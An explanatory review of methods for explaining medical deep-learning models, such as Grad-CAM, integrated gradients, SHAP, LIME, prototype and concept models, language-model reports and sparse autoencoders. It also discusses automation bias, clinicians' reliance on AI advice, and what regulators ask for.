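# Explaining deep learning in medicine: the methods, the evidence and what regulators ask for

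## What a black box is in medicine, and what an explanation is meant to do

Deep-learning software learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use it to read scans, score patients' risks and suggest diagnoses. Many of these systems do well in tests but are black boxes, meaning that people cannot trace how they get from a patient's data to an output, even when they can see all the model's numbers. Doctors, computer scientists and regulators disagree about whether a black box needs an explanation before clinicians use it. An explanation can please clinicians or win their trust without making care safer, so its appeal to clinicians and its effect on safety need to be judged separately.

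### A network that reads chest X-rays

CheXNet (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) is a convenient example because it is simple by current standards and its makers described it in detail. The program takes a frontal chest X-ray and outputs one number, the probability that the patient has pneumonia. On 420 test images, it scored 0.435 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, compared with an average of 0.387 for four radiologists.

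CheXNet is a deep neural network, a sequence of 121 layers that each do simple arithmetic. The X-ray enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. The last step converts the final sum into a number between 0 and 1. *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Disease Classification* (Bahram, Omer and Mohammed, 2026) reports 6.96 million weights in a network of this design and 85.8 million in a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network tested on the same X-rays.

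A training procedure set those weights automatically. Rajpurkar and colleagues began with a network already trained on a general image collection, then trained it further on 98,637 X-rays. Each X-ray had a label, pneumonia or no pneumonia, which other software had extracted from the radiologist's written report. After every batch of 16 images, the training procedure measured the network's error and shifted the weights slightly to reduce it. The error for a pneumonia image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to pneumonia, so it is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. The researchers scaled the errors so that the few pneumonia images counted, in total, for as much as the many others.

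This procedure favours any pattern in the image that predicts the label, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with the lungs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn. Suppose one hospital sends in most of the pneumonia cases and prints its own marker on every film. A network can then lower its error by responding to the marker. The marker would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease.

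Suppose a doctor asks why the output for one patient is 0.85. The hospital could print every weight and every intermediate sum, but the printout, though complete and correct, would be useless to her. No single weight stands for fluid in the lung or the edge of the heart, and the effect of each one depends on the image and on millions of others. Barez and colleagues recount work from 2014 which found that early layers detect edges and deeper layers respond to more complex patterns, but this falls far short of explaining one patient's 0.85. The network's designers can hardly explain it better than the doctor can. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that developers only have to design the training process, and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

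This kind of opacity has little to do with secrecy, because a model can be a black box even when anyone can download it for free. A company can also keep a formula secret when it is only three lines long.

### Explanation, interpretability and transparency

Alongside the probability, CheXNet produces a heat map, an overlay that colours the parts of the X-ray a method rates as most influential on the output. This is a post hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate step produces after training. For models that take a table of measurements, the usual counterpart is a feature attribution, a set of scores that divides the output among inputs such as age or a blood test.

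Because the explanation comes from an added step, it can misdescribe the model's calculation. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022) defends the field but concedes that even a faithful heat map leaves a gap in the doctor's understanding. A pixel has no meaning by itself. If the colour lies over a kidney, the doctor recognises the kidney but can't tell whether the model responded to it or to something else in the same place. A high importance score for blood glucose is easier to use, because glucose means the same thing to her however the model uses it.

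An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a points-based risk score, needs no second calculation to explain its output, because a person can read the steps that produced it. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke-prediction model that is as readable as the scoring methods doctors already use.

Transparency means disclosing a product's purpose, data, performance and limits. Rajpurkar and colleagues were fairly transparent in this sense. They reported where the images came from, how they obtained the labels, and that neither the network nor the radiologists saw side views or patient histories. A hospital deciding whether to use CheXNet would want to know all of that, but it doesn't explain the 0.85.

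The literature uses "explainability" for several different things. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, complain that writers mistakenly use it interchangeably with "interpretability" and "transparency". They use it for techniques that make opaque models understandable. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* uses it for built-in explanations as well. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* cites a definition in which explainability concerns the model's internal logic, which is roughly what Abgrall and colleagues mean by interpretability. Legal texts can be ambiguous too. The European Union's AI Act, as Abgrall and colleagues quote it, requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output. That could mean a good manual or a reason for each result, and they read it as a requirement for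 documentation. Readers therefore have to work out what a writer means by the claim that medical AI "must be explainable".

### What an explanation might be for

It also matters who wants the explanation, and why. The use that gets most attention is helping a clinician catch a wrong output. The doctor has the X-ray, the 0.85 and the heat map, and must decide whether to treat. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves such decisions only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. In their example, a program answers that a maze has a way through and draws the path, which anyone can trace to check the answer. A list of influential features rarely allows such a check. A heat map can sometimes expose an error, for instance by highlighting an artefact outside the lung. But it may also highlight a plausible patch of lung when the output is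 wrong, or an odd spot when the output is right.

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tasks from earlier experiments. Explanations clearly made the human and the AI together better than either alone in only five tasks, the same five in which the explanation let people check the AI's answer. But Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as checkable, and only one of the 29 tasks, on sepsis treatment, was medical. So the tally supports their theory but doesn't settle whether it holds in medicine. Evidence on this job has to come from reader studies, in which clinicians judge the same kind of cases with and without a given aid. Some of the AI's outputs must be wrong, and the researchers must report those cases separately.

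A developer looking for faults in a model needs a faithful explanation, since an unfaithful one points to the wrong fault. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records, in which a visit from a priest turned out to be a strong predictor. Knowing this is of little use to a doctor at the bedside, but it shows a developer that the model may fail wherever visiting habits differ. Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters much less for a single decision at the bedside, where the doctor mainly needs to be able to check the answer. The natural way to test whether an explanation helps developers is to plant a known fault in a model and see whether the explanation reveals it. Cinà and colleagues say that developers discard the vast majority of models before the test phase because explanation methods show them to be clinically implausible.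 If so, finding faults would be the most valuable use of explanations, but they give no figures.

Regulators have to judge how a product performs across all the patients it will be used on. The central evidence for this is clinical trials and external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or times not used to build it. Explanations of single outputs are a poor substitute. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that clinicians see the alerts from a widely used sepsis alarm one patient at a time and cannot judge how it performs over a whole population. An explanation method might still reveal to a regulator that a model's good average performance depends on a shortcut.

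Patients may want to understand a decision or contest it. Abgrall and colleagues worry that opaque systems weaken informed consent and encourage a new paternalism in which the computer knows best. To contest a decision, a patient has to learn which facts about them counted and whether those facts are correct, and a coloured image of their lungs does not provide that information. Studies would need to measure whether patients understand the explanations they receive and whether they manage to get wrong decisions changed.

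An explanation may also matter when deciding who is liable for a mistake. Sánchez notes that a clinician may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. He relays a report that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. A court in such a case would need records of the system's output, what the clinician saw and why she acted as she did. An explanation could form part of that record, though an approximate one is weak evidence of what happened inside the model.

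Much of the thinking about liability assumes that the software advises and the doctor decides. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* argues that this is unlikely to hold on a busy ward because of automation bias.

### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition from earlier work, which covers errors of commission and errors of omission. A doctor commits an error of commission if she prescribes antibiotics because CheXNet's output is 0.85, although the lungs look clear to her. She makes an error of omission if the output is 0.05 and she therefore misses a shadow she would otherwise have seen.

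Both kinds appear in experiments with breast radiologists that Sánchez reviews. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. In another, ten readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers unaided but only 39% with an AI that missed them. These figures probably overstate the everyday problem, because the first experiment used a simulated AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and the second used a small set of images with an unusually high share of errors. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, so clinicians are even less likely to notice the failures that remain.

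The opposite failing is under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Fok and Weld object to grading people by outcomes. Two patients can look identical on every measurement and still turn out differently, and it seems unfair to call the same decision appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other. They would ask whether the clinician deferred when the AI was more likely than the clinician to be right. They have a point about single patients, but over many patients it is still informative to count how often clinicians reject wrong advice, even if nobody could score 100%.

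An example shows why that count has to be kept separate from overall accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a clinician working alone is right in 70% of cases. She follows the AI's advice in 60% of cases, whether or not it is right, and uses her own judgement in the rest. She gets 48 correct answers by following the advice (80% of 60) and 28 by judging for herself (70% of 40), for a total of 76. The hospital then adds a persuasive explanation, and she follows the advice in 90% of cases, again whether or not it is right. She now gets 72 correct answers by following the advice and 7 by judging for herself, for a total of 79.

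But in the 20 cases where the advice is wrong, she can be right only when she does not follow it. Before the explanation, she judges 8 of those cases herself and gets 5.6 right on average. Afterwards, she judges only 2 herself and gets 1.4 right on average. The last line of the table is for a different kind of explanation, which helps her tell good advice from bad.

| How the clinician uses the advice | Correct when advice is right (80 cases) | Correct when advice is wrong (20 cases) | Total correct |
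|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 60% of all advice | 70.4 | 5.6 | 76.0 |
| Follows 90% of all advice | 77.6 | 1.4 | 79.0 |
| Follows 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice | 77.6 | 9.8 | 87.4 |

The score rises from 76 to 79 only because the AI is right more often than she is. If she followed all of its advice, she would score 80 and catch none of its errors. If the AI were right in only 60 of 100 cases at a new hospital, following 90% of its advice instead of 60% would lower her score from 64 to 61. The example also assumes that she is as accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the rest. Some X-rays are hard for everyone, so in every row she would probably catch fewer errors than shown.

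In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work out the general relation between reliance on AI advice and accuracy for yes/no decisions, in which rejecting the advice means giving the opposite answer. They imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and two explanations that each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. Without an explanation, people follow half of the advice. With the first explanation, they follow only 30%, all of it correct. With the second, they follow 90%, and the 10% they reject is all correct. The two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy.

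An experiment has produced a result close to the worked example. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose, but people became no better at catching the AI's mistakes. The participants were not professional car buyers, let alone clinicians, so we can infer little from these figures about how large the effect would be in a radiology department.

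## How the explanation methods work

An explanation's content partly determines whether it can help a clinician reject wrong advice. A coloured X-ray, a table of scores and a written paragraph come from very different calculations, and each leaves out something the clinician may need to know.

### Heat maps

Grad-CAM is a common way to make heat maps for convolutional networks, the type of image network that CheXNet is. The layers of such a network produce feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly a learned pattern is present at each place in the image. Later layers have coarser grids but respond to more complex patterns. *Grad-CAM* uses the maps from the last convolutional layer, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) expect to offer the best compromise between detail and meaning.

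The calculation starts from the network's score for one class, such as pneumonia, before the final step turns the score into a probability. For each value in a feature map, the software works out a gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change if that value rose slightly. The average of these gradients over the whole map becomes the map's weight. The software then multiplies every map by its weight, adds up the results and replaces negative totals with zero:

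αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Here y is the class score, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, Z is the number of positions in the map, αₖ is the map's weight, and L is the finished heat map.

Suppose the last layer has only two feature maps, each with zeros everywhere except one spot. The first has a value of 3 at the lower left and a weight of 0.5. The second has a value of 2 at the upper right and a weight of −0.4. The weighted sum is 1.5 at the lower left and −0.8 at the upper right. Negative values are dropped, so only the lower left gets any colour, and the doctor never sees that the pattern at the upper right counted against pneumonia. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the picture, and because keeping them makes the maps worse at locating objects. This is sensible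 for a photograph of a cat beside a dog, but in an X-ray, evidence against a disease can matter as much as evidence for it.

The result is also coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues got 14 by 14 grids from the networks they used, which gives one value for each block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The software enlarges and smooths the grid to fit the image, so the soft outline of a coloured patch comes from the enlargement and does not trace the edge of a lesion. Using one average gradient per map also assumes that the rest of the network behaves roughly linearly, as if the score rose in proportion to each map.

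The integrated gradients method scores individual pixels. It does not simply use each pixel's own gradient as the score, because that gradient can be zero even when the pixel matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1.

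Their solution is to begin with a baseline, usually a completely black image, and change it gradually into the real one. At each step the software calculates every pixel's gradient. It averages these along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

F is the model, x the image, b the baseline and t the fraction of the way from b to x. In the single-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. The scores always sum to this change. If the baseline is a black image that gives a pneumonia probability of 0.02 and the patient's X-ray gives 0.85, the pixel scores sum to 0.83. The researchers found that 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral closely enough in practice.

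In radiology, a black baseline can give low scores to pixels that the network relies on. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits each score into two factors, the accumulated gradient and the distance between the input and the baseline. For a pixel that is already black, the distance from a black baseline is zero, so its score is zero however strongly the network responds to it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so if a network detects a collapsed lung from the dark band of air beside it, that band will score close to zero. A grey baseline would avoid this, but it would also change the scores of all the other pixels.

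Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The high scores fell on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, with positive scores around the rim of each lesion and negative scores inside it. The researchers concluded that the network relies on the lesion's boundary. The scores don't show whether it responds to the boundary's sharpness, its shape or the change in colour across it. The researchers also acknowledge that their method doesn't reveal how inputs interact or what logic the network applies.

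Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) note in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that heat maps in general show where a model focused but not what it focused on. Selvaraju and colleagues give the example of an animal photograph in which the map locates the cat but doesn't make clear why the network calls it a tiger cat. They combine Grad-CAM with a finer pixel map, which brings out the stripes and pointed ears, but people still have to guess that the stripes were what mattered.

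In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) treat Grad-CAM as a measuring tool whose output is not yet an explanation. They want an explanation to be a statement in words that predicts the model's output on new images, so that others can prove it wrong. They tried this on a model that scores microscope images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, with a higher score predicting a worse outlook. Earlier analyses suggested that aggressive tumour tissue and tumour cells among fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. The researchers moved the model's viewing window across the tissue and watched the score. It rose as tumour cells among fat came into view, as expected, but it also rose with healthy glands and, in one place, with immune cells. These tests were informal, covered only one model and took more work than a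 heat map, but they gave the researchers a specific claim to correct.

### Feature attribution

LIME and SHAP are well-known ways to calculate feature attributions for models that use patient records. Both can work without access to the model's weights.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one patient's data, each with different items missing, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs, using only a handful of inputs and giving more weight to the copies most like the real patient's data. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys out a different selection in each copy.

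This assumes that a weighted sum can imitate the model well for patients who resemble the real one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that the imitation can be very different from the network. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is highly non-linear even close to the patient. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the altered copies and reporting this with the explanation. The choice of what to remove also matters. For example, greying out patches would never reveal that a model was responding to the overall tint of a photograph, or to the exposure setting of a particular X-ray machine.

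SHAP divides a model's output among its inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the inputs as the players. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of death from age and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. The predicted risk is 10% with neither input known, 25% with lactate only, 15% with age only and 40% with both. SHAP divides the rise of 30 percentage points, from 10% to 40%, between the two inputs.

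How much each input adds depends on which one comes first, so SHAP averages over both orders:

| Order in which the inputs become known | Points added by lactate | Points added by age |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 15 (from 10% to 25%) | 15 (from 25% to 40%) |
| Age, then lactate | 25 (from 15% to 40%) | 5 (from 10% to 15%) |
| Average | 20 | 10 |

Lactate gets 20 points and age gets 10, which add up to 30. With n inputs, the general formula for the score of input i is

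φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and f(S) is the model's prediction given only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is one half.

Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive scoring method that meets three conditions. The scores must sum to the output, a missing input must get no credit, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. This proof makes SHAP attractive, but scores that meet these conditions may still leave out what a doctor wants to know. In the example, lactate alone adds 15 points and age alone adds 5, which makes 20. The other 10 points appear only when the model has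 both values, perhaps because high lactate is more dangerous in old people. SHAP splits those 10 points equally between lactate and age, so its scores don't show the interaction. A model that predicted 30% from lactate alone and 20% from age alone would have no such interaction, yet its scores would also be 20 and 10.

There can also be more than one reasonable way to share the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero, the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because raising the other input would not change the output. The Shapley calculation gives each input half. The researchers call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

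Exact SHAP scores quickly become impractical to compute as inputs are added. Two inputs have four possible combinations of known and unknown, but 20 inputs have more than a million. Most models also can't accept a missing blood test result, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the predictions. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the usual approximations assume that inputs are independent and that the model is linear. Real measurements are rarely independent. If the software fills in age and pregnancy separately, it may run the model on a pregnant woman of 80, and that prediction will affect the scores.

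The starting point of 10% is the average prediction for a reference group, so it depends on who is in that group. If the group consists of intensive care patients who mostly have high lactate, the starting point will be higher and lactate may get a much smaller score for the same patient. A score of 20 points describes how the model calculated its prediction. Lowering the patient's lactate would not necessarily cut the risk by 20 points, because high lactate may be a sign of the illness that threatens the patient rather than its cause.

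### Similar cases and altered images

A system can also justify an output by showing earlier cases. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, cite a survey that found this and Grad-CAM to be the two most common explanation methods in dermatology. Their own software begins with the embedding of the new image, the list of numbers that the network calculates just before its final output. It compares this list with the embeddings of the training images by their cosine, which measures whether two lists point in the same direction:

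similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The lists (3, 1) and (6, 2) point in the same direction, so their similarity is 1, while (3, 1) and (−1, 3) are at right angles and have a similarity of 0. For each new image, Xu and colleagues show the two most similar images from patients with a similar skin tone and the most similar one from a patient with a different skin tone.

Doctors are used to comparing cases, and each retrieved image can come with a biopsy-confirmed diagnosis. But the method assumes that images with similar embeddings are alike in a medically relevant way. Two photographs may have similar embeddings because both contain a ruler. Xu and colleagues show only cases whose label matches the prediction. If the network mistakes a harmless mole for a melanoma, the user sees three real melanomas that resemble it. Showing the nearest cases whatever their diagnosis would make it easier to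 notice that similar-looking moles were often harmless.

A counterfactual image shows what would have to change in the input for the classifier's output to be different. Software that can generate realistic medical images alters the patient's X-ray little by little, looking for an image that falls on the other side of the classifier's threshold but stays as close as possible to the original. If the pneumonia probability falls from 0.85 to 0.40 once a shadow at the base of the right lung has faded, the doctor can compare the two images and infer that the shadow mattered. The same idea works for tables of measurements. A program might report that the patient would have been below the alarm threshold with a lactate of 1.8 instead of 4.

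Images are harder because the changes must be realistic. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a tiny, designed change to an image of one thing, such as a microscope, can push its score for another label, such as elephant, to zero. A change like that could flip a diagnosis without telling the doctor anything, so the generator must make only visible, plausible changes. Nicolson and colleagues object that generators offer limited guarantees of this. A generator might fade the shadow but also shift the heart or erase a rib. The doctor then can't tell which change flipped the output, and another generator might flip it with different changes.

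### Models that people can read

Interpretable models avoid the separate explanation step, at least in part. An additive model calculates one contribution from each input and adds them up:

output = b + f₁(age) + f₂(lactate) + …

Each f is a curve that the developer can print as a graph. A doctor can look up the patient's age on one graph and the lactate on another, and the model adds these same values to make its prediction. She can also spot a curve that makes no medical sense, such as one where the risk drops suddenly at age 65.

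An additive model's readability depends on keeping the inputs separate. A model that added percentage points could not reproduce the predictions in the SHAP example. If lactate adds 15 points and age adds 5, the risk with both is 30%, whereas the original model predicted 40%. The developer can add a term for the combination of high lactate and old age, but this takes another graph, and models with many such terms become hard to follow. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction that depends on hundreds or thousands of inputs, even if they can inspect all the weights. An image has far too many pixels for this approach, so readable image models need some intermediate step.

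Prototype networks use patches of training images, called prototypes, for that step. The network compares patches of a new image with the prototypes and calculates a similarity score for each prototype. The output is a weighted sum of these scores. Nicolson and colleagues built such a model to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. They divided the range from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 intervals and used 65 prototypes. The sonographer sees patches of the new scan beside patches of earlier scans of known age, with the message "this looks like that".

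Nobody could study 65 comparisons for every scan, so the researchers removed connections with small weights and retrained the model. The four prototypes on display then accounted for an average of 80% of the model's reasoning, up from 42%. Readers can follow the weighted sum, but a deep network still calculates the similarities, and readers can't see what makes two patches alike. One sonographer in the study complained that the box sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the forehead, while the new scan showed the head in another position.

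A concept bottleneck uses medical terms instead of the patches. One network scores the X-ray for each of several findings, such as fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart or a dense patch of lung. A second, simple model calculates the diagnosis from these scores alone. A doctor who disagrees with the score for fluid can correct it and see how the diagnosis changes, which neither a heat map nor a SHAP score allows.

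According to Nicolson and colleagues, concept methods typically need people to define the concepts in advance and label the training images with them. A system can't use a sign of disease that nobody thought to include. The network that detects the concepts also remains a black box, so its scores may rely on a shortcut that the explanation doesn't show. If most training images with fluid around the lung also contain a drainage tube, a high score for "fluid" may partly reflect the presence of a tube.

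Two-stage systems show an intermediate step on the image. One model outlines the organs or lesions, and another makes the diagnosis from the outlines or from measurements of them. A doctor can check whether the outline follows the lesion, but can't check a heat map this way because there is no correct heat map to compare it with. In a strict version of the design, the second model never sees the original image, so it can't use anything the first one left out.

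*Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes a looser approach. The software outlines a skin lesion and measures three of the features that dermatologists look for. For asymmetry, it lays a mirror image over the lesion and divides the difference between the two by the lesion's area. It measures the border by its average curvature and the colour by the spread of hue, saturation and brightness. Dermatologists also consider a lesion's internal structure, but the researchers left it out because they had no detailed expert labels for it.

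In this system, a vision transformer turns the image into an embedding, and training pulls that embedding towards the three measurements of the same lesion. The classifier makes the diagnosis from the embedding, not from the measurements themselves, and the embedding may still contain other information. A statement that the border is irregular can therefore correctly describe the lesion without being the reason for the output.

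### Text from language models

Language models can put an explanation into sentences in several ways. In all of them, the model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far, including the user's question, to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then selects one.

In the simplest arrangement, a model gives its answer first and then its reasons. Xu and colleagues used separate models for the diagnosis and the explanation. Their own image classifier chose the diagnosis. They then sent the image and the diagnosis, even when it was wrong, to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process pictures, and asked it only to write the explanation. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's calculations, so it could describe the skin and list the textbook signs of the disease, but it could not report why the classifier chose that label.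 In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by writing that the two halves of the mole did not match.

Zheng and colleagues give their language model, DeepSeek, more information. They convert the measurements of asymmetry, border and colour into five levels of severity and put these into the prompt, along with descriptions such as "blue-gray areas", which another program selects by matching the image with phrases. DeepSeek then writes the report, and a doctor can compare its statements with the measurements. The report still has the underlying system's weakness, because the classifier may have relied on something other than these features.

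In step-by-step reasoning, often called chain of thought, the model writes its reasons before its answer. For a patient with fever and a cough, it might write that these symptoms suggest an infection, then that the X-ray shows a shadow in the right lung, and finally that the diagnosis is pneumonia. Since each token depends on the text before it, the written steps influence the answer, unlike reasons added afterwards. But the model also processes the original prompt at every step, so a detail that the steps never mention, such as the name of the ward, can still affect the diagnosis. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) states that it remains unclear whether the outputs of these models are faithful to the reasoning that users see.

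Some researchers have instead used the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the text contributes to the processing of every other part. Software can colour the words in a patient's record by these weights, as in a heat map. Sundararajan and colleagues advise against using these weights in place of attribution, because an input can also affect the output by routes other than attention.

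Systems that cite sources usually find them by retrieval. The software converts the doctor's question into an embedding and searches a collection of guidelines or papers for passages with similar embeddings. It adds the best matches to the prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. A model can also produce references without a search, but it generates them like any other text, so the sources may not exist.

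A doctor can check a citation by opening the guideline and seeing whether it recommends the drug at that dose, which is the kind of verification that Fok and Weld consider decisive. The passage may be real but concern children, or it may support a weaker claim than the one the model made. Even a perfect citation supports only a general medical statement. It doesn't establish that the statement applies to this patient, or that the model would have answered differently without the passage.

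### Readable features inside medical foundation models

Newer research tries to describe what a network has learned instead of explaining its outputs from the outside. Much of it concerns foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Such a model might turn a tissue image into an embedding of 768 numbers, from which a small classifier predicts the course of a cancer. The individual numbers have no clear meaning. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) describes them as "very polysemantic", meaning that each responds to many unrelated things.

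A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the embedding as a longer list in which few entries are active at a time. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, expand 768 numbers into 3,840. An encoder calculates the long list h from the embedding z, and a decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from the list:

h = max(0, W₁(z − b) + c)

z′ = W₂h + b

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b and c to make the following quantity as small as possible:

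‖z′ − z‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h)

The squared term is the error in rebuilding the embedding. The rest penalizes activity in the list, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the largest entries. Because the list has thousands of entries and only a few are active for each image, researchers hope that each entry, or feature, will represent one concept. To identify that concept, they collect the images that activate the feature most strongly and look for what those images have in common.

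Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied the method to embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI slices from two models, BiomedParse, which is biomedical, and DINOv3, which is general-purpose. MedGemma, a language model that can process images, described the 100 most consistent features from each model. A separate run of MedGemma then picked the right description from five options for 83 DINOv3 features and 70 BiomedParse features, where guessing would give about 20. The test covered only the best features among thousands, and no doctor checked the descriptions. The scans showed normal anatomy, so the experiment doesn't show whether features for diseases would be as clear.

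Wesp and colleagues report that ten features recovered 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance in recognising anatomy. This percentage overstates the result because guessing already scores 0.5 on the scale used. The full embedding scored 0.907 and the ten features about 0.80, so the features kept roughly 73% of the improvement over guessing. The researchers also ran the procedure on an untrained network with random weights. The autoencoder could sometimes rebuild the untrained network's meaningless embeddings almost as well as the real ones, so accurate rebuilding alone does not show that the features mean anything.

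In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) found that features from a sparse autoencoder were easier to interpret than the original numbers in MedCLIP, a model that links chest X-rays with reports. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) obtained 16,384 features from MAIRA-2, a model that drafts radiology reports. A language model described each feature from examples, and the researchers tested whether the description could predict when the feature would be active on new examples. Only 288 descriptions (1.8%) scored above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 46% scored below 0.5, the level of guessing. The clear features included one for the placement or removal of chest tubes and one for the use of the word "however". The language model saw only the text, not the X-rays, so the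 test itself may have caused some of the failures.

A recognisable feature shows that the network contains certain information, but the network may not use it for a given output. Researchers can investigate this by changing the feature. Bouzid and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's direction to MAIRA-2's internal values while it wrote a report, and checked whether the report changed as intended and otherwise stayed the same. They had mixed success, depending on the feature.

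Witte and colleagues used changes of this kind to deal with a possible shortcut. They took matching images of 8,141 prostate tissue samples from two imaging set-ups and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the set-ups using the 3,840 features. The features with the largest weights were the ones that reflected the equipment. The researchers set these features to zero and trained another classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. Removing the features improved predictions on images from different set-ups, although the best number to remove depended on whether the new images resembled the training images. Developers can use this method without doctors having to interpret the features.

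*PSF-Med* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to another problem, the tendency of medical models to change their answers when somebody rewords the question. About 77 of the roughly 16,000 features in its autoencoder for MedGemma are active for each token, which is still a lot to interpret.

It is also unclear how much the features depend on the autoencoder rather than the medical model. The autoencoder's training starts from random weights, so a second run may produce different features. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) cites evidence that autoencoders like the one in the formulas above give more consistent features than some that keep only the largest entries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an autoencoder can function well even if its features are not reproducible. Before citing a feature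 as the reason for a diagnosis, a hospital would need to know that the feature would reappear if the autoencoder were retrained.

### The methods compared

| Method | Output | Typical medical use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Coarse heat map for one class | X-rays, skin photographs, tissue images | Marks a region but not what mattered in it; hides evidence against the class |
| Integrated gradients | Score for each pixel or other input | Retinal photographs | Scores depend on the baseline |
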